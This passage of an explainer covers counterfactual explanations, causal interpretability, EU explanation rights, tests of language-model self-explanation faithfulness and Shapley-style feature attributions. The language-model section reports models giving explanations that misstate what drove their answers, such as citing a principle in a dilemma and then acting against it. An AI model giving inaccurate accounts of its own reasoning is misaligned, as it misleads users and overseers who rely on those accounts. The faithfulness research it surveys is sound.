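Unrealistic answers are harder to rule out than fractions. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, the researchers kept every feature within the range seen in training. In one answer, a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. Such limits apply to each feature separately, so they would still allow an income of 20 with a credit limit of 20. A stricter search could penalize records far from the training data, or accept only records of real past borrowers.

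A search can also hold fixed whatever a person cannot change, such as age or race. This is sensible for giving advice, but it removes useful evidence of discrimination. Under all three distances, the final answers for the two Black students in the table of results included being white. The researchers point out that an answer that changes race shows that the decision depends on race, but race may still matter when an answer leaves it unchanged. For example, the white students' answers left race unchanged, although the same network had scored them. A lender should therefore run two searches, one that lets race vary to audit the model and one that holds it fixed to advise the applicant.

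### Advice that fails the person who follows it

The nearest change puts a person exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval, so after a small shift in the model she can be refused despite making the change. Suppose the applicant raises her income to 65 over the next year. Meanwhile, the lender refits the formula on newer loans, and the constant moves from −1.0 to −1.2. Her score is −1.2 + 2.6 − 1.6 = −0.2, and the lender refuses her again. Retraining a network can move the boundary even when the data hardly change, because equally accurate networks can reach different decisions about the same person.

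The lender could add a margin by aiming for a score of 0.3 instead of 0. It would then have told her she needed an income of 72.5, which still gets her the loan under the new formula, with a score of 0.1. But she would need a higher income than the old model required, and a bigger change to the formula would still get her rejected. The lender could instead promise to honour its answer for a fixed period, or at least date it.

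A change can also improve the prediction without improving the person's prospects, as when borrowers ask for higher credit limits to improve their debt ratio. The search does not rule out such changes, because its formula includes the model's output but not the chance of repayment.

The researchers give two reasons for leaving causes out and treating features as independent. First, explanations can help people find errors in their records, and an error in one entry can occur without an error in another. Second, they consider an accurate causal model of features such as pregnancies, age and body mass index extremely difficult to build and to explain to the public. The first reason is a good one for someone checking whether the lender recorded 2 missed payments when she had only 1. It does not justify a patient reading the diabetes answer as advice to change her insulin level, and the researchers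 accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need a causal model.

### When a what-if question has an answer

The features discussed so far are direct inputs to the model. A network that judges photographs receives only pixels, so a smile is not one of its inputs. To find out how the network would have rated a face if the person had smiled, we need the photograph as it would have looked then. Besides changing the mouth, a smile lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, more in some people than in others.

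In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out when such a question has a determinate answer. They consider a class of models, such as all those that predict directly from the image, where each model comes with an account of how the attributes and the image arise. If two models in the class can agree on all the observational data (the images, their attributes and the predictions) but give different answers to the what-if question, the data do not settle it. If models that agree on the data always give the same answer, Hwang and colleagues call the class causally interpretable for that question.

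They proved that models that predict directly from the image never meet this criterion, for any attribute. In their example, one network's prediction of attractiveness depends on the smile itself, while another's depends on an unrecorded factor that was present whenever someone smiled. Both networks rate a smiling man as attractive. Had he not smiled, the first would have changed its prediction and the second would not, and no collection of ordinary photographs can show which of the two a developer has. An assessor can still edit the smile out of the picture and run the network. That gives an exact answer for the edited picture, but other editing software would produce a different picture and perhaps a different answer.

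A concept-based model avoids only part of the difficulty. It first estimates concepts from the image, such as smiling, high cheekbones and gender, and then predicts from those alone, so anyone can switch "smiling" from yes to no. But if smiling makes cheekbones look higher, the estimate for "high cheekbones" will still reflect the smile after the switch.

Suppose 60% of smiling people have high cheekbones and 30% of others do, and the model rates a face as attractive if it has a smile or high cheekbones. A photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. Without the smile, he would keep the rating only if his cheekbones still looked high. Two accounts of faces fit the percentages equally well:

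- How a person's cheekbones look when smiling is unrelated to how they look otherwise. His chance of keeping the rating is then 30%.
- Some 60% of people have a face shape that shows high cheekbones whenever they smile, and half of these people show them without smiling too. He must be one of the 60%, so his chance is 50%.

The example is from Hwang and colleagues, who give 20% for the unrelated case. The probabilities they state imply 30%, but the conclusion is the same. More photographs would not help, because each shows a person either smiling or not.

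They proved that a concept-based model gives a determinate answer if and only if the change in question doesn't affect any other concept the model uses. For the question about smiling, the model may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones. Someone can then calculate the answer. Suppose the model estimates from a photograph that the person is a woman with probability 0.9, and rates 80% of smiling women and 60% of smiling men as attractive. Had the person smiled, the model would have rated them attractive with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

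Whether the condition holds depends on the question as well as the model. The model with all three concepts can predict the effect of lowering the cheekbones, since neither smiling nor gender is an effect of cheekbones. It can also predict the result when the question specifies both the smile and the cheekbones.

Leaving concepts out makes a model less accurate. Hwang and colleagues tested this on artificial images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit influenced the bar. The model that used the digit, the colour and the bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how its predictions would change with a different digit were far off. Dropping the bar made these estimates correct and the predictions less accurate. The estimates for a change of colour were correct for all the models, because colour affected neither the digit nor the bar.

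To apply the condition, developers need a correct list of what the changed attribute affects, but not a complete causal diagram. For faces, making that list is partly guesswork. On real photographs of celebrities, a model that used smiling and gender predicted higher attractiveness for people if they had smiled. That agrees with common sense, but the researchers had no true answer to check it against, although they did for the digits.

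An assessor can determine exactly what any concept-based model returns when the smile concept is switched and the other concepts stay the same. This is narrower than determining what would have happened if the person had smiled, and it is a mistake to report the first result as the second.

### What European law requires

In 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations anyway. The EU's Court of Justice has since found that the GDPR does contain such a right, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

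A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The judges held that a person subject to such a decision can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

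The judgment mentions feature changes in one paragraph. The judges wrote that a national court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. In its press release, the CJEU similarly wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate". This wording permits such explanations but doesn't require them, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention variations. The judges also didn't say how to measure which variation is smallest, how many a company should report or whether the person must be able to achieve them. A lender could therefore report a nearest change with most of the faults described above and still plausibly argue that it complied.

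Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Article 86 doesn't mention variations either.

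It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes credit assessment among the affected uses. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

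Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant refused by a fully automated system would therefore rely on the GDPR. The AI Act should matter more when a loan officer makes the decision after seeing a model's score.

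## Testing whether a language model's explanations predict its answers

Language models can explain their answers in words, which gives an assessor another way to predict the effect of a feature change. The lender could give the applicant's record to a language model, get a refusal and ask for the reason. Suppose the model writes that her 2 missed payments outweighed an adequate income. The applicant can understand this explanation more easily than a set of ICE curves. But the model wrote it by predicting words, as it writes everything else, and the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the refusal.

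*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and utility. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's computation, plausible if people find it understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve a goal. Language models easily write plausible explanations, but faithfulness is hard to check directly, so researchers often test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs.

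### How the test works

The observer can be a person or another language model. One round of the test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The assessor changes the question, for example by giving the applicant no missed payments.
3. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question.
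4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the changed question, and the assessor marks both predictions.

After many rounds, the assessor works out how often the observer was right with the explanation and without it. The difference is the simulatability gain. Raw gains are hard to compare, because an observer who is right 95% of the time without explanations can gain at most 5 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

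normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. A rise from 50% to 55% would give only 0.10. A score of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make the observer less accurate.

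The score measures the net reduction in mistakes. An observer who predicts 80% of answers correctly without explanations makes 20 mistakes in 100 rounds. Explanations that correct 5 of these and cause no new ones score 0.25, but so do explanations that correct 12 and cause 7 new ones. An assessor should therefore count new mistakes separately.

### Eighteen models on structured records

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues' own experiment. They turned rows from six tables into short descriptions of people. They then asked models whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would recur, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. A seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs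 of original and changed questions. The researchers used five language models as observers.

Each of the 18 models tested wrote explanations that, on average, helped observers predict its answers. The normalised gain ranged from 0.11 for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows some of the results. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it.

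| Model | Observers right without explanation | Observers right with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |

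Larger Qwen 3 models had higher gains, but there was no such trend among the proprietary models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whether or not it describes the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary in an entry-level job despite her degree. In the changed question, she had a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' new answers correctly when they had the model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the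 other model's.

Across the five families, models' own explanations produced normalised gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the substitutes did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes still produced gains of 28% to 33%, roughly nine-tenths of those from the models' own explanations, so most of the benefit came from content that another model could have written. This is probably because the models weigh such cases in similar ways.

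The share of highly misleading explanations may overstate the harm, since it includes cases the observers would have got wrong anyway. Some individual cases are still troubling. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same, so a reader of either model's explanation would have confidently predicted the wrong answer.

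The dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Some models scored below zero on them, including Gemma 3 12B at −30.4%. In the income data, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to sex and race did not, which is some evidence against the idea that models hide the influence of sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task.

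Inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall. Even a perfect observer could not reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that a perfect observer could reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the gain achieved with the explanations.

### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

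A record with ten named features limits an explanation to a few possible causes, but ordinary prompts have no such fixed list of features. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator read models' responses to mostly real user prompts and pick out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

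In this test, an observer reads a conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The researchers asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. The explanations did not help any of five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. These explanations named specific edits with confidence but were often wrong, and relying on them did more harm to strong observers because they could already predict well from the conversation. Three tools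 that read a model's internal activity did not help strong observers either.

Narrower training worked better. The researchers showed the models a proposed edit and trained them to predict, yes or no, whether it would change their behaviour. On conversations held back from training, both models became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8. They could learn to judge a suggested cause but not to reliably name the right one themselves.

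A model's written reasoning can also leave out the cause of its answer. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) showed that training can produce very predictive explanations in a narrower domain. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state its rule for a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and rewarded rules that matched its responses to actual requests. An observer then predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The normalised gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

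A model rewarded for consistency can give a rule such as "be safe", which is consistent with almost any response and predicts nothing. Models in early attempts often collapsed to this rule. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for what the model would refuse, what it would write and under which conditions. They also scored each rule with a jury of model instances that followed different ethical theories, since such jurors tend to disagree about a vague rule. The training data also has to contain both requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

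### People and models as observers

Explanations look more useful when the observer is weaker. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalising, with gains of about 0.34 and 0.23. Part of Qwen's gain came from correcting its tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen predicted a change in 39% of cases without explanations and 20% with them. An explanation can reduce such errors without giving the observer much information about the model.

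In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth found a similar pattern on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. They also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, first without explanations and then with them, a design Hase and Bansal had used in 2020.

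The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of only 0.05, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The sample is small, but a large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is bad for anyone who has to decide when to rely on a model. The participants' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, but that detail did not determine the model's answer.

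The study also gives a reason not to use models as cheap substitutes for people. The automated observer made the same prediction as the human participants on only about 60% of the questions, and chance agreement on yes-or-no questions would be around 50%. If loan officers will read the explanations, the assessor should test the explanations on loan officers.

An automated observer may barely use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of separate text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. Observers that received only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. These observers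 were apparently solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding examples and explanations changed few of their predictions.

Methods can have the same average score even when their explanations differ in relevance. Two methods both averaged 0.712, but for biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and the other used words like "Dentistry" and "teeth". Explanations helped most on datasets with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

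Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops observers from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help them just by revealing which label stands for which class. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that did only this, for example revealing which label meant "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden names, and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

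Mayne and colleagues subtract observers' accuracy without explanations from their accuracy with them, so an observer cannot create a gain by solving the task itself. The test can still miss the benefit of good explanations if an observer ignores them, because it will then score the same with good and bad ones.

### The changed question and the baseline

The result also depends on which changed questions are used. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Changing one feature alone can produce an impossible person, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Changing one feature at a time also cannot show whether an explanation captures how features combine.

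The distance between the original input and the changed one matters because an explanation covers only part of what determines a model's answers. In an example that Mayne and colleagues repeat from earlier work, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know what weight it would give for the bill. The normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell each time the researchers raised the maximum number of changed features, from 1 to 3 and then to 5. A score therefore means little unless the assessor also reports the distance.

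Hong and Roth compared seven ways of changing a question. Language models wrote the changed questions for three of them, and the other four used fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Explanations raised the human participants' accuracy most, by 6 points, when the edit added a fact, and lowered it by 2 points on the questions that GPT-3.5 wrote. The kind of edit that showed the largest gain also differed between the weaker and stronger automated observers.

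The form of the explanation can matter even more. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares explanations that models write themselves with feature scores put into words. Three models answered questions about a passage, and an automated observer predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The researchers scored the importance of sentences or words by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each form of explanation added to the share of answers the observer predicted exactly.

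| Explanation given to the observer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential features in a language model's fluent wording | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

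A plain template that quoted one sentence beat the models' own justifications, and fluent wording did not help. The step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its value carried over to predicting other models. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama 3 and an average of 18.2 when the observer was predicting the other two models. The reasoning often discusses what the passage does and doesn't contain, which helps anyone answer a second question about the passage. On Mayne and colleagues' records, the Qwen 3 models' reasoning was less helpful than their final explanations, which were about a fifth as long.

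The measured gain from an explanation depends on the baseline. The observer normally sees the model's original answer in both rounds. Mayne and colleagues also tried a looser baseline, in which the observer saw only the changed question. Qwen 3 0.6B then had the highest gain in its family instead of the lowest. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, so seeing its original answer helped the observer a lot, and the looser baseline counted that help as part of the explanation's gain. A stricter baseline gives the observer another model's explanation of the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, this reduces the gain from 35.9% to 4.3 percentage points.

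To test whether explanations are useful, an assessor should include the original answer in the baseline, but to test whether the model has revealed something about itself, the assessor should compare against the other model's explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement between the two main studies. Both tested Qwen3-8B, whose explanations had a normalised gain of 29% on Mayne and colleagues' structured records but no benefit on Karvonen and colleagues' conversations. Its reasoning mode was on in the first study and off in the second, but this is unlikely to be the cause, since the Gemma 3 models have no such mode and did well on the records. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the tasks account for the difference.

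The investigator looked for unexpected behaviour, which made the test even harder. On a typical medical record, a model that gives the textbook reason for its answer will often be right about itself. When the behaviour is unexpected, the textbook reason is more likely to be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence about explanations of strange behaviour, the kind that usually matters for auditing, but weaker evidence about explanations in general.

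Observer strength helps explain why the trained explanations had opposite effects on weak and strong observers, but it can't be the whole answer. Mayne and colleagues' two strongest observers still gained about 5 points, and the untrained explanations in the other study didn't help even the weakest observers.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to imitate an investigator's reports, which can teach a model the style of a well-supported explanation without making its explanations accurate. Pres and colleagues instead rewarded explanations that matched what the model did. Their task was also much easier, because a rule for one category of requests only has to separate refusals from other responses. Nobody seems to have tried their reward on the messier conversations.

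The studies also disagree about whether a model can explain or predict its own behaviour better than another model can, but they used different kinds of comparison model. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage over models that had only given the same answer to the same question. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect themselves and each other, with about 24,000 examples in each case. After that training, the other model did as well as the model itself. The two results could both be right if a model's advantage is familiarity with its own usual behaviour, which another model can learn from enough examples.

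## Withholding a feature from a model of tabular data

Most models of tabular data (records with a fixed list of named features, like the lender's) can't return an output unless every feature has a value. An assessor who wants to know what a model does without one of its features therefore usually has to substitute something for it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and together they use more than a dozen ways to fill in what was removed. Four of these ways matter most for tables, and they can lead to different decisions about the same applicant.

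### Four ways to withhold missed payments

Suppose the lender wants to score our applicant, who has an income of 40 and 2 missed payments, without using her missed payments. Among its past borrowers, people with higher incomes missed fewer payments, and the average number was 2 − 0.02 × income. Those who earned 40 therefore missed 1.2 payments on average.

| Operation | Missed payments used | Score | Decision | Question it answers |
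|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.6 | Approve | What would she score with a clean record? |
| Set to the population average | 1 | −0.2 | Refuse | What would she score with an average record? |
| Average over the values likely at her income | 1.2 on average | −0.36 | Refuse | What score should someone expect who knows only her income? |
| Refit without the feature | None | −0.36 | Refuse | What would she score if the lender had never collected this feature? |

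Setting missed payments to zero changes the feature rather than withholding it, because zero is a real value and the best one an applicant can have. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) note in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that using zero makes sense when each feature records whether a word appears in a document, because zero then means the word is absent.

The population average is a more neutral choice, but entering it isn't always the same as entering each person's value and averaging the outputs. The two methods give the same result for the loan formula because it is linear. In the small decision tree described earlier, applicants with 2 or more missed payments need an income of 60 and everyone else needs 30. If we enter the average of 1 missed payment, our applicant gets the loan. If we instead enter each past borrower's number in turn, and 30% of them missed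 2 or more payments, she gets the loan only 70% of the time.

Averaging over the likely values keeps the record realistic, but it requires a second model to estimate which values are likely given the other features, and that model can be wrong. Refitting without the feature avoids invented values, but it produces a different model, so it is weak evidence about how the existing one uses the feature.

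### How income becomes a proxy feature

The last two operations give the same score because of a property of least squares. Let *y* be the outcome that the lender fits, *x* income and *z* missed payments. The full fit is

y = a + b·x + c·z + e

where *e* is the error. Least squares chooses the weights so that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with both features. The lender can fit missed payments to income in the same way, with error *u*:

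z = d + g·x + u

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (a + c·d) + (b + c·g)·x + (c·u + e)

The last bracket averages zero and is uncorrelated with income. Only the least-squares fit has that property, so the first two brackets are the constant and the weight that the lender would get by refitting on income alone. This is the omitted-variable formula:

refitted weight = b + c·g

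For the loan, the refitted weight is 0.04 + (−0.8 × −0.02) = 0.056, and the constant is −1.0 + (−0.8 × 2) = −2.6. The new rule is *s* = −2.6 + 0.056 × income, which gives our applicant −0.36. Averaging the original formula over the likely numbers of missed payments gives the same answer because it involves the same substitution. With a tree or a neural network, refitting and averaging can give different answers.

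Income has become a proxy feature. Its new weight includes 0.016 that reflects the correlation between income and missed payments. The lender no longer uses missed payments directly, but it gives low earners lower scores because people with low incomes tend to miss more payments. Someone who earns 40 and has never missed a payment scored 0.6 under the old formula and now scores −0.36, so the lender refuses a loan that it would have approved. Someone who earns 50 and has missed 3 payments goes from −1.4 to 0.2 and gets the loan.

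The income weight stays at 0.04 only if missed payments have no weight in the full formula (*c* = 0) or have no linear relationship with income (*g* = 0). Likewise, when an organisation removes a sensitive feature, such as race or sex, and refits the model, the remaining features take over as much of its effect as their correlation with it allows.

### Shapley values

With several features, the effect of withholding one can depend on which others are already missing. Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every order. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, an assessor starts with every feature withheld, reveals them one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

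φ_i = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R and i) − v(S_R)]

Here *M* is the number of features, *R* runs over the M! orders, S_R is the set of features revealed before feature *i*, and *v* is the average output when the assessor knows only the features in brackets.

Our applicant has only two features, so there are two orders in which to reveal them. With nothing revealed, the average score is 0.2. Revealing only her income gives −0.2, revealing only her missed payments gives −0.6, and revealing both gives −1.0. If income comes first, it changes the score by −0.4, and missed payments then change it by −0.8. The other order gives the same two numbers, so the Shapley values are −0.8 for missed payments and −0.4 for income. They add up to −1.2, the difference between her score and the average. In any linear model, this version of the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's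 value and its average.

Marginal Shapley values replace a withheld feature with values from the whole population, while conditional Shapley values use values from people who share the features already revealed. For example, if a person's 2 missed payments are revealed but their income is withheld, conditional Shapley values use the incomes of people with 2 missed payments, who might earn 40 on average.

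| Order | Change from missed payments | Change from income |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Missed payments first | −1.2 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.92 | −0.28 |

When missed payments come first, income adds nothing, because 40 is what anyone would have guessed from her record.

Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Under the refitted rule, which uses only income, revealing her missed payments first still lowers the expected score from 0.2 to −0.36, because they suggest a low income. The conditional value of each feature is therefore −0.28, while the marginal values are −0.56 for income and 0 for missed payments. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a linear model of mortality, where body mass index received credit although the model did not use it.

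Marginal values fail in another way, because they can depend on records that never occur. The network in the earlier example of correlated features scores ordinary borrowers at 0.02 × income, but subtracts 2 when the credit limit is more than half of income. Borrower A has an income of 20, a limit of 5 and a score of 0.4. Filling in A's limit from all four borrowers gives scores of 0.4 twice and −1.6 twice, which average −0.6. Withholding the limit therefore appears to lower A's score by 1.0, although the limit does not affect the score of any real borrower.

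Chen and colleagues argue for using marginal Shapley values to answer questions about the model and conditional ones to answer questions about the data. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because a feature's marginal value in a linear score is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. Their distinction seems right, which makes marginal values the better choice for judging a model, provided that the assessor checks for unrealistic records.

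Computing either version exactly is rarely possible for large tables. Twelve features can be ordered in 479 million ways, so SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, approximates the values by sampling. Fernández-Loría and colleagues applied SHAP to a model that picks Facebook users for an advertisement aimed at people over 50, based on the pages those users have liked. For one 34-year-old whom the model picked, they ran SHAP five times and listed the three most important pages each time. Only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all five lists. The lists became stable when they took eight times as many samples.

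### Importance across a whole dataset

Shapley values usually concern one prediction. To find out how much a feature matters to a model's accuracy overall, assessors often use permutation importance. They shuffle one feature's column, so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measure how much the average error rises:

importance = average error after shuffling − average error before

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) refits the model without a feature and measures how much the error rises. Unlike shuffling, it requires one extra fit per feature.

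For a linear model with squared error, both measures have simple formulas. Let *c* be the feature's weight, Var its variance and *r* its correlation with the only other feature. Shuffling raises the error by 2 × c² × Var, and refitting raises it by c² × Var × (1 − r²). The table shows both increases for missed payments, a feature with a weight of −0.8 and a variance of 0.8.

| Correlation with income | Permutation importance | LOCO importance |
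|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| −0.45 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| −0.95 | 1.02 | 0.05 |

The formula's weight for missed payments is the same in every row. LOCO falls because income can replace more and more of the information lost when missed payments are withheld. A low LOCO score therefore means that the other features can replace the withheld one, but the model may still rely on it heavily. If the lender recorded both monthly and annual income, each would score close to zero, and a lender that deleted both because of their scores would lose everything it knew about income. Withholding correlated features as a group avoids this mistake. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly scores groups of features to explain single predictions. It proves that scores for separate features cannot capture some very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

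Permutation importance doesn't have this problem, but shuffling creates records unlike any in the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A linear model treats such records much like any others, but a flexible model may output anything for them. In the network with credit limits, shuffling gives borrower A the limit of C or D half the time, and A's score then drops by 2. The limit looks important for the same bad reason as before. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies this behaviour of flexible models as a significant source of error, and suggests either refitting the model after shuffling or shuffling only among plausible values.

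Borgonovo and colleagues developed a version of the second remedy. They predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. In the loan example, each borrower would keep the number of missed payments predicted from their income and receive another borrower's prediction error. This can still produce impossible values, such as −1 missed payments. To prevent that, the researchers first convert each feature's values to ranks and place the ranks on a bell curve. Converting back after shuffling keeps every value within the observed range. They proved that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features have a bell-shaped joint distribution. Like LOCO, the resulting score measures only the information in the feature that the other features lack.

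### Why the scores don't predict a feature change

Shapley values describe the applicant's score, so they don't show her which changes would get her the loan. Suppose she could bring either feature to its average. With 1 missed payment she would score −0.2, and with an income of 50 she would score −0.6, so neither change is enough on its own. Making both would raise her score to 0.2 and get her the loan. If the lender approved anyone who scored at least −0.7, either change would be enough, but her Shapley values would still be −0.8 and −0.4.

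Computing the values for the decision instead of the score still doesn't show whether she needs both changes or either one is enough. The calculation starts from her actual record, with a refusal counted as 0 and an approval as 1. If she needs both changes, the second one made gets all the credit, and if either is enough, the first one does. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets 0.5 in both cases.

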